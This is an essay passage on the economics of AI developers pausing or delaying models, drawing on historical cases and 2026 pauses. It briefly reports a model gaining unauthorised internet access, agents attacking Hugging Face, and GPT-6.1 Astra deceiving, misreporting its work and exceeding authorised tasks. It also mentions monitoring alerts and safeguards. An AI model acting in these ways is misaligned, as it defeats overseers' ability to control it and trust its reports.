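To find out why, Igami estimated how readily buyers substituted new drives for old ones, what the drives cost to make, and what each kind of company must have paid to switch. He then simulated how the industry would have developed if companies had ignored the harm to their existing sales. In the published version, Igami (2017) attributes at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and new companies to this harm, called the replacement effect. Incumbents delayed even though they had lower switching costs and strong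 reasons to pre-empt their rivals. The two-year lag was observed directly, but the 57% depends on a model of how companies made decisions. Customers could buy the smaller drives from the new companies in the meantime, so the incumbents bore much of the cost of waiting.

A company's new product can take sales from its old one, which is called the replacement effect. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to delay a model, because a competitor would soon take the old model's sales anyway. The effect matters more to a company with a profitable business that AI could replace, such as Google with its search advertising before ChatGPT.

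### When a month's delay pays for itself

A company may also gain from waiting if it can use the time to find faults. Suppose delaying a launch by a month would cost $100 million in profit, and the product has a 4% chance of a fault that would cost the company $5 billion. If a month of testing would cut that chance to 1%, the expected loss would fall from $200 million to $50 million. Waiting would then save $150 million on average and cost $100 million, leaving the company $50 million better off.

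The company shouldn't wait a second month, because that would cost another $100 million and even perfect testing could save only the remaining $50 million. Waiting also has no value if nobody uses the time to learn or repair anything, as when a company postpones a launch for publicity while its engineers work on something else.

Competition can change the answer by making delay more expensive. If a rival is about to launch a similar product and the month's delay would cost $200 million, the company should go ahead despite the 4% risk. But if the rival launches first and its product fails, the company learns about the fault without suffering the failure itself. This is part of what Montgomery and Lieberman meant by the resolution of uncertainty. When two companies each hope to learn from the other's mistakes, both may wait. AI companies have rarely done this, which suggests that they think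 they would lose more by launching late than they would gain from what they learned.

### Who has enough to lose?

A company can't lose more than it has. If the company in the example were worth only $1 billion, the fault would bankrupt it and the victims would go without most of their compensation. Reducing the risk by three percentage points would then save its owners $30 million, too little to justify a delay that costs $100 million. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof* because it can't pay the full damages a court could order.

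With the same reduction in risk, a company should wait only if the delay costs less than 3% of what it could lose. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a company should wait. A small company with steady sales may lose very little from a month's delay and choose to wait. A start-up that must launch before its money runs out has much less reason to wait, since it might go bankrupt anyway without the launch.

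Large companies with several businesses have the strongest reasons for caution. Google and Microsoft have assets that courts can seize, and a scandal involving an AI product could damage sales of their other products. A company that sells only a chatbot has less to protect. Companies that supply banks and health care providers are also more cautious, because those customers answer to regulators for failures in the systems they use and may cancel contracts after an accident. A developer that publishes its model's weights and has few assets has the least reason for caution, because it may earn nothing from most of the people who use the model, and anyone harmed would struggle to recover much from it.

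OpenAI and Anthropic have become more cautious as they have grown. Their shares are now valuable enough that an accident could cost their owners a great deal, and companies that want to sell shares to the public have good reason to avoid one. But higher revenue also makes each month's delay more expensive. Growth makes such a company more patient only if the value it could lose rises faster than its monthly profit from launching.

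Even a very large company has too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most 5% of that amount, and they would lose no more if the damage were ten times as large. Liability can therefore encourage a company to spend a month preventing an expensive accident but not a year preventing a global disaster.

Waiting to launch doesn't protect a company from every legal risk. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded. Launching later wouldn't have removed that liability, because the authors objected to how the company had obtained the books.

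Liability can even delay a safer product. In the 1960s, researchers at the cigarette company Liggett & Myers believed they had found a way to remove some of the cancer-causing substances in smoke. According to Saunders and Levine, Liggett abandoned the new cigarette partly because selling it would have implied that its other cigarettes were unsafe. Philip Morris had also threatened to retaliate. Much of this account comes from a complaint against the tobacco companies, so the accusers chose the evidence. Nobody has shown that the cigarette would have reduced cancer in people, either. But the motive is plausible, and an AI company could have a similar one if announcing a better safeguard would draw attention to weaknesses in the one its customers were using.

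### How cheaply can a follower copy?

Followers save money because they know what works. In *Pioneer advantage*, Cahill (1996) recommends that they wait through a new product's "long useless stage", then imitate and improve it as the market begins to grow. Matsushita did this so often that it earned a nickname meaning "electronics that have been copied". It usually let Sony innovate, then relied on its own strengths in manufacturing and marketing.

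AI developers can copy some abilities cheaply. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained a reasoning model called s1 on only 1,000 questions, using worked answers from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and s1 beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on the training that turned an existing model into R1.

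These figures cover only the last step. The s1 team started from a capable model that Alibaba had trained and published. DeepSeek had spent nearly $6 million on the final training run for R1's underlying model, and neither of its figures includes earlier research or chip purchases. A follower without a good model to start from would have to spend much more.

Copying has continued on a larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Even at ten cents each, the exchanges would have cost about $1.6 million. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much those exchanges improved the other companies' models. The four-month lag of open-weight models behind the closed frontier is better evidence that competitors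 can reproduce most advances quickly, whether by copying answers, reading papers or making the same discoveries themselves.

Whether following is more profitable than leading depends on how much the leader earns before the copy arrives. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop, a copy costs $50 million and arrives four months later, and the two companies earn the same afterwards. Leading is more profitable only if the leader makes more than $950 million of extra profit in those four months, or about $240 million a month. In practice, the leader may keep some customers after the copy appears, which lowers the profit it needs in those four months. The rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue suggests that many customers will pay for the best available model even though a cheaper one will soon be almost as good.

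A follower that only copies also can't take the lead. In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) describe how a follower can overtake a pioneer either by finding a better position in the market, as Nestlé's Taster's Choice coffee did against Maxwell House's Maxim, or by innovating. An AI developer that wanted to overtake the leader would have to do some expensive research of its own.

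Cheap copying could slow frontier development if it left the leader too little profit to recover its costs. So far, investors seem to expect enough profit to keep funding the work. Copying may affect releases more than development, since a leader might keep a model in-house, and give up some sales, to stop competitors from training on its answers.

### AT&T and the answering machine

In the 1930s AT&T controlled most of the American telephone system and owned Bell Labs, one of the world's best industrial laboratories. Clarence Hickman, an engineer there, worked on the Telegraphone, an existing device that recorded sound magnetically on piano wire. The wire had to move at about six feet per second, Hickman recalled in a letter reproduced in Brady's *Clarence Hickman #2*. He reduced this to about nine inches per second by using thin tape instead. For six months in 1934, people who called Bell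 Labs could leave a recorded message, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Wu writes in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* that AT&T then ordered Bell Labs to stop its research on magnetic recording. Managers feared that people would use the telephone less if they might be recorded. Business partners might worry that a recording could undermine a written contract, and others might avoid discussing anything embarrassing. Smithsonian Magazine reports a claim that AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business, but the claim came from a company that had failed to sell the Telegraphone and had reason to blame AT&T.

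The decision made some commercial sense, although the fear was mistaken. Like Arrow's incumbent, which had a secure 10 and could gain only an uncertain 2, AT&T had little to gain from answering machines compared with what it earned from calls. No competing telephone company was about to offer the machines to AT&T's customers.

Wu's title exaggerates the delay. The 60 years are roughly how long Hickman's work stayed hidden before the historian Mark Clark found his notebook in the company's archives. Meanwhile, others were developing magnetic recording. The Computer History Museum's *1935* describes how the engineer Fritz Pfleumer patented a paper tape coated with iron powder in 1928 and licensed it to the German company AEG. AEG showed a recorder with a stronger plastic tape in Berlin in August 1935, only a year after the trial at Bell Labs. Its 1938 model sounded better and cost much less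 than steel-tape machines such as Bell's.

AT&T therefore did little to delay magnetic recording itself, but it probably delayed its use in America, where tape arrived from Germany after the Second World War, according to Communications of the ACM. Nobody can say how much earlier Bell would have sold it, since the Depression and the war would have held back a new consumer product anyway.

AT&T more clearly delayed answering machines. It didn't offer the technology to its customers until 17 years after the trial. Answering machines based on phonographs had existed since the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition largely confined them to large companies' private telephone systems. AT&T could do this because an answering machine was useful only when connected to a telephone line, and AT&T controlled most of the lines. It lost little by waiting, apart from whatever it could have earned by selling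 recorders.

### Kodak and the digital camera

Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, completed the first portable digital camera in 1975, and the company decided not to sell it. The popular story is that Kodak hid the camera to protect its film business and went bankrupt as a result. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) instead reports that managers doubted people wanted to look at photographs on a television, and that the camera was expensive and took poor pictures.

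Sony's experience supports them, because Sony had no film business to protect and ran into the same problems. In 1981 it demonstrated an electronic camera with about 280,000 pixels, when a frame of ordinary film recorded the equivalent of about 10 million. Sony expected to charge about $660, while most film cameras in use had cost less than $50. It took another six years to bring the camera to market.

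Kodak also invested heavily in digital photography. In 1986 it built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels, and in 1991 it introduced a digital camera for professionals that cost at least $20,000. It designed and made a cheaper camera that Apple began selling in 1994, and in 2004 and 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. Yet its digital photography business didn't break even until 2003. By then many companies could buy the same components and assemble a camera, so prices and profits were low. Smartphones soon made most separate cameras unnecessary, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

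People who worked at Kodak and historians still dispute the popular story about how much the company wanted to protect film. Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, calls the accusation "overblown" and points out that Kodak gave digital products a separate division, free from the constraints of the film business. Shih ran that division from 1997 to 2003, so he is defending his own work. He admits that leaving film early would have meant giving up billions of dollars in profit.

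Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude that fear of losing film sales can't fully explain Kodak's decline, though they think it probably affected some decisions. Kodak's Photo CD, introduced in 1992, shows how hard the motives are to separate. Customers took pictures on film and received digital copies on a disc. This protected film sales, but it also gave people much sharper pictures than digital cameras of the time could.

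Kodak's decision in 1975 probably delayed digital photography very little. Cameras needed better sensors, cheaper memory and home computers before most people would want them, and Kodak later helped to improve the sensors. Sony, Canon and others were working on electronic cameras too, and Kodak couldn't stop them the way AT&T could stop people from attaching machines to its lines. The decision may not have hurt Kodak much either. An analyst estimated that its early work on electronic photography was losing $200 million to $400 million a year, so starting sooner might have meant losing money for longer.

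AI developers are more like Kodak than AT&T. None of them controls a network that its competitors must use, so a developer that delays its own product for commercial reasons leaves the others free to launch theirs. A chip supplier or cloud company has more power to delay others, but it usually earns more when its customers go faster.

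## Which AI developers have held back, and what did it cost them?

AI developers have postponed releases since at least 2019, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic postponed training too. None has published a figure for what it lost. Most of them probably lost little, because they waited for weeks or months, went on selling older models and kept some research going. The main exception is Google, which kept its chatbot from the public until a competitor had launched one and then spent years catching up.

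### Leaders with time to spare

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, and its warning attracted far more attention than an ordinary release would have, so critics called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI also couldn't keep the technology to itself for the nine months before it released the full model. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released its own, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, which could mean either that the staged release had worked or that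 the danger had been small all along.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, more than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests. The company launched ChatGPT with an older model in November, but Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing in February, so the model was already in commercial use five weeks before OpenAI announced it. GPT-4 then stayed in first place for about a year, so OpenAI could probably have waited longer without losing its lead.

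Anthropic took a bigger risk when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company explained that it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up AI progress, and was now releasing it because the public could already use models that were nearly as good. By then ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. Nobody knows whether Claude would have become as popular if it had come out first, but Anthropic gave up that chance. Its restraint may also have delayed, by up to half a year, the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT. That is longer than any pause announced in 2026.

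In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the general public, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's own staff could use the model, so the restriction did little to slow research. By July the company was selling the general public Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. Anthropic lost a few months of general sales, but a developer short of chips might have rationed such an expensive model anyway.

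### An incumbent with a business to protect

Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't let outsiders try it until August 2022, when it began a small trial. Two of the engineers behind its chatbot research, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had pressed for a public release. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives told them that the program didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers told employees that a mistake would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

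These worries were reasonable, since chatbots of the time often made things up. But Google also earned most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for ads. The replacement effect and safety concerns both favoured waiting, so we can't tell from Google's behaviour which mattered more. Once a competitor threatened its search business, Google launched the Bard chatbot within four months, although chatbots still made things up. The timing suggests that commercial concerns mattered a great deal.

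Google lost some of its best researchers and the leading position in chatbots because of the delay. In 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer and De Freitas back. In February 2023, as Google hurried to launch Bard, an advertisement for the chatbot contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Yet Google's search revenue kept growing, so the company lost much less than people predicted when ChatGPT appeared.

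### What OpenAI stopped in August and September

The restraint in 2026 affected more of the development process than in earlier cases. The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic held back between July and December.

| What the company held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and sales |
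| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and sales |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Sales |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; successor released 17 November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller research projects and sales |
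| Anthropic: general release of some advanced models | No end date announced | Sales of Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic: capability research with each new frontier model | 14 days after training | Safety and security research |

In response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored a more limited way to run code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause and said the company's largest run was still on hold. OpenAI was using smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended.

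Separately, OpenAI disclosed on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. The company's Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, required it to do so.

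The delay was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. Two days later it began offering the model to a limited set of organisations and promised paying ChatGPT users access within days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Astra ranked first on Epoch's index, so the August pauses evidently didn't stop OpenAI from taking the lead.

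OpenAI gave up some revenue by limiting Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI planned to widen access later, so it postponed some of these sales rather than losing them.

Customers otherwise noticed little. tbreak pointed out that OpenAI's service in the United Arab Emirates kept running during the August pause. It also quoted Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who called the announcement "safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' own precautions can work without government supervision.

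### OpenAI's September pause and its "competitive cost"

On 20 September an internal research model gained internet access that OpenAI hadn't authorised. The company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that set off the most serious kind of alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Either the teams didn't classify this alert as one of those, or the new procedure didn't work as planned.

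OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used teams of AI agents to search for weaknesses in its research systems and fixed what they found. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

OpenAI didn't announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought the pause was still under way. In a separate review, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

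In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. If the pause delayed its models by 11 days, then at a given date they would score about 0.4 points lower on the Epoch index, or have a time horizon about 6% shorter. The true delay could be longer, because engineers had to secure and restart many kinds of work, or shorter, because researchers could analyse old results and plan new experiments during the pause. OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the setback, because it was arguing for shared standards that would bind its competitors too.

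Lasting safety measures may set OpenAI back more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it monitors. If that use takes up a quarter of the company's research computing and the budget is fixed, OpenAI would have enough computing power for about 5% less research, a loss of about two and a half weeks' work a year.

Security work takes people as well as chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that training will be safe, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make models much more capable. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically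 On Team Humanity'*, he accepts that such precautions slow development and says they are worth it. Taking them before every such run slows a company down a little, even if it hasn't announced a pause.

### Anthropic's delay after its stock market debut

Anthropic had also paused parts of its training in the late summer. The delay it announced on 30 November was different because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. He said Anthropic had raised the security and alignment standards it must meet before pretraining its next model.

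Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the six-week delay to protect its models' weights from theft and to improve its training data. It has set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security work, mainly from teams that train and run models, and more than 100 others are following, including some senior technical leaders. If they don't return to their old teams in January, the transfers might slow Anthropic beyond the six weeks.

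Amodei concedes in a note to his essay that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). During a pretraining delay, Anthropic can presumably also keep improving the models it already has, since much of the field's recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

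In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". Amodei compares it with the gaps between leading American companies, which he puts at a few months. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. If Anthropic is tied for first place, the delay would put it behind unless its rivals also slow down.

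Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the delay to inadequate safeguards against misuse. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company limited internal use of one model during further testing. Limiting internal use is the stronger step, because it can slow research as well as sales. But Anthropic hasn't stopped working with unreleased models altogether. According to Business Standard, it disclosed on the same day that some had helped develop a new algorithm in cryptography.

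Amodei wrote that these postponements led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but he gave no amount. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it had new products to sell while it held others back.

The 14-day bar on using a new model for capability research should set Anthropic back much less. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, Anthropic loses a little over two days of progress, and if it doubles the speed, a week. The bar overlaps with the safety checks a model must pass before staff can use it at all, so if those checks take ten days, the bar adds only four. Anthropic calls the bar an experiment and may lengthen it.

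The company had enough money to wait. It had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement, and was worth around $1.3 trillion afterwards. Because it had already sold the shares, a bad reaction from investors couldn't reduce the amount it had raised. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost the company little, or that better security was worth more than the lost time. Other news could also have moved the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that caution benefits a company financially.

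Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. thezvi thinks the record is mixed. He says the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes dictate its choice in ways that aren't obvious. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 supports Amodei's account better than the events of 2026 do. At the time, the company had no chatbot income, had not been embarrassed by an incident, and gained little publicity from holding back a model few people knew about.

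### Developers that carried on

The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause had almost no visible effect on the companies it addressed. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier. Musk signed the letter about two weeks after incorporating xAI, which released its first model, Grok, that November.

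Google was behind, so it did not slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between the end of September and mid-November 2026, although Hassabis broadly supported pacing. Google gave cybersecurity partners early access, which gave defenders a head start of about two weeks without requiring Google to slow its research. Anthropic had earlier provided similar early access to Mythos Preview over a longer period.

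Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. This shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement. But Meta was trailing OpenAI and Anthropic, so the delay probably had little effect on the frontier, and companies that are behind often have other reasons to be late. In 2025, Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, according to The Wall Street Journal.

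No leading Chinese developer appears to have announced a safety pause like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Moonshot AI and Z.ai kept publishing strong models in 2026 and have said little publicly about their reasoning.

Chinese developers do miss deadlines. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed the successor to R1 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Such delays can slow a company as much as a voluntary pause, but they aren't evidence that it would wait when it could go ahead. Chinese companies may also hold models back without announcing it, as Anthropic did in 2022. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, especially since Chinese developers have no evaluators who report to the public as METR's team at Anthropic does.

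### Caution or an unfinished model?

A company with a late model has good reason to blame safety, because customers and officials are likely to think better of a careful company than of one whose model isn't good enough. Before 2026, though, developers often gave ordinary explanations. In April 2025 Altman postponed GPT-5 by a few months because OpenAI could make it better than planned, had trouble combining its parts and needed enough servers for the expected demand, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but by November Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* describes the delay as part of a wider slowdown, in which OpenAI and Google were also reportedly disappointed with their latest models. Anthropic never released a model under that name.

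OpenAI may have had both safety and competitive reasons for delaying its 2025 open-weight model. In June Altman postponed it by about a month because researchers had achieved something unexpected. In July he postponed it again, indefinitely, for more safety tests, and pointed out that OpenAI couldn't recall the weights once they were published. But Aidan Clark, who led the team, said they needed time to make sure they would be proud of the model in every respect. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, earlier the same day, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, and OpenAI might have wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison.

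The research OpenAI published when it released the model in August makes the safety explanation more believable. Its staff had deliberately trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model in those areas. This was the right kind of test for a model that anyone could modify. But the team may also have been improving the model's quality at the same time.

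OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but cancelled the release on 28 September, the day before its developer conference. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model hadn't met OpenAI's safety standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, because the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks.

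These safety problems are also product faults, since a business wouldn't want to pay for an agent that ignores its instructions and misreports its work. Fixing them would make the model both safer and easier to sell, so OpenAI could have had both safety and commercial reasons to wait.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version. OpenAI had planned a release in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade. Google and Anthropic launched strong models in that period. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which the new model beat by 5.2% on a test of agents at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra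 was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, so the company was still willing to release more powerful models.

Test results would be the best evidence of why OpenAI waited. If GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at paid work but failed safety tests that GPT-6.2 later passed, the delay led to a safer model. If GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 behaved about equally badly, and GPT-6.2 was just cheaper and more capable, OpenAI was probably waiting for a better product. Outside evaluators could run the same tests on both versions. They could also check whether employees freely used GPT-6.1 for their own research after the company judged it unfit for customers.

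A rule that a company wrote in advance is better evidence of caution than an explanation it gives afterwards. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra in August looks like caution partly because the Preparedness Framework already required it. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than OpenAI had decided when the safeguards were sufficient. What employees did during the delay also matters. A company that moves engineers to security work and leaves its chips idle is giving something up, but one that keeps the same people working on the same model may just be finishing it.

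Companies can also disguise caution as an ordinary delay. A company that finds a dangerous fault shortly before selling shares might blame the delay on server capacity to avoid alarming investors. Companies can therefore exaggerate or hide their restraint in their public explanations.

Anthropic's delay looks cautious by most of these standards, since the company reassigned more than 100 people and said what they would work on. But outsiders can't tell whether the pretraining run would have been ready in November anyway. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, but without a published standard for what would satisfy him, Anthropic could describe either starting on time or waiting longer as careful. Its embedded evaluators could settle much of this by reporting whether the chips, data and code were ready in November, and which safeguards had changed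 by the time training began.

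## Who gains if a rule slows every developer?

A company that calls for slower AI development may want to slow down itself, to have every developer slow down, or to have only its rivals slow down. Suppose a company expects to be worth $100 billion if everyone races, $120 billion if everyone slows down, and $60 billion if it slows down while the others race. It would support a rule that slows everyone and keep racing until there was one, which would not be hypocritical. If it expected to be worth $150 billion when only its rivals slowed down, it would also have a reason to lobby for a rule that exempts it.

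In Gan's race model, a company must expect a far larger safety benefit from a month's delay to accept it alone than to accept it under a rule that binds every developer. A company that expects a benefit between those two levels would welcome the rule but keep racing without it.

Anthropic took roughly this position in mid-2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company wrote that stopping alone would only change who was in front. Its later six-week delay shows that it will also slow down a little by itself, though a company willing to delay six weeks alone may not be willing to delay a year.

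OpenAI once promised to go much further on its own. Its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI several times since then, and OpenAI has kept competing. OpenAI could argue that nobody has come close enough to human-level AI.

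### Would a common rule keep the leaders ahead?

Depending on the rule, a slowdown could help leaders by keeping others from overtaking them, or help followers by letting them catch up. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, both work at the same speed, and a rule lasts a year.

| Rule | Follower's lag after a year |
|---|---|
| None | Six months |
| Everyone stops | Six months |
| Nobody may go beyond the leader's present level | None |
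| Only the leader slows down, to half speed | None |

Smaller companies mostly object to a rule that stops everyone. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he argues that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, says a slowdown that companies arranged privately would protect those with the most computing power, money and customers.

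In a post on X that The Code archived, Amodei wrote that Anthropic instead prefers a version of pacing that would slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up, which would hurt the leaders' business. Bellamy's institute could then reach the frontier in about six months. The leaders would struggle to charge much for a model if an open-weight developer were giving away one just as good.

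A developer's place in the race doesn't predict its view very well. Google and Musk's xAI were both behind in September, when Hassabis broadly supported pacing. Meta was also behind, but Mark Zuckerberg didn't endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product.

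Musk had an unusually clear business interest in the six-month pause he supported in 2023. His new company, xAI, had no model yet and could have caught up with GPT-4 while the pause kept OpenAI from moving past it. But he had also been warning about AI since at least 2014, so his support for the pause doesn't show which reason mattered more.

### Investors and chip makers

AI companies spend partly to keep up with each other. If three competitors each cut $20 billion from their training budgets at the same time, none would fall behind the others, and their shareholders would save $60 billion, minus whatever the companies would have earned from better models. A fund with shares in all three would have the most to gain. If only one company made the cut, its shareholders would save $20 billion but might lose far more in sales.

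Several large technology companies own stakes in AI developers they also supply. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, own stakes in Anthropic, as aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*. All three rent computing power to AI companies, so if the developers they invested in spent less on training, these investors would lose part of that amount in sales.

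The developers have also promised much of the money already. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting for years. These fixed bills reduce what a slowdown would save and make it more important to keep revenue growing. But the paper goes too far in concluding that investors have bet on speed and won't let the companies slow down, because a company can use chips it has already paid for to serve customers or do safety research.

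The leading developers might still welcome a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), first published in The Conversation, argues that a pause would let them recover some of their costs and give them a respectable explanation if their models stopped improving. The second suggestion looks weaker after November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that scored well above their predecessors.

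Chip makers have the simplest interest in speed. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from chips for data centres, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed Amodei's call. In 2025 he had already complained that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang may sincerely believe that the danger is exaggerated, but his company would lose orders if a law limited computing power.

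Other rules might barely affect Nvidia. During the waiting period that Amodei proposes, for example, a developer could keep using its chips to serve customers. Safety measures also use computing power, as OpenAI's new monitoring does. If Nvidia opposed waiting periods as strongly as limits on data centres, lost orders wouldn't fully explain its opposition.

### Employees and everyone outside the race

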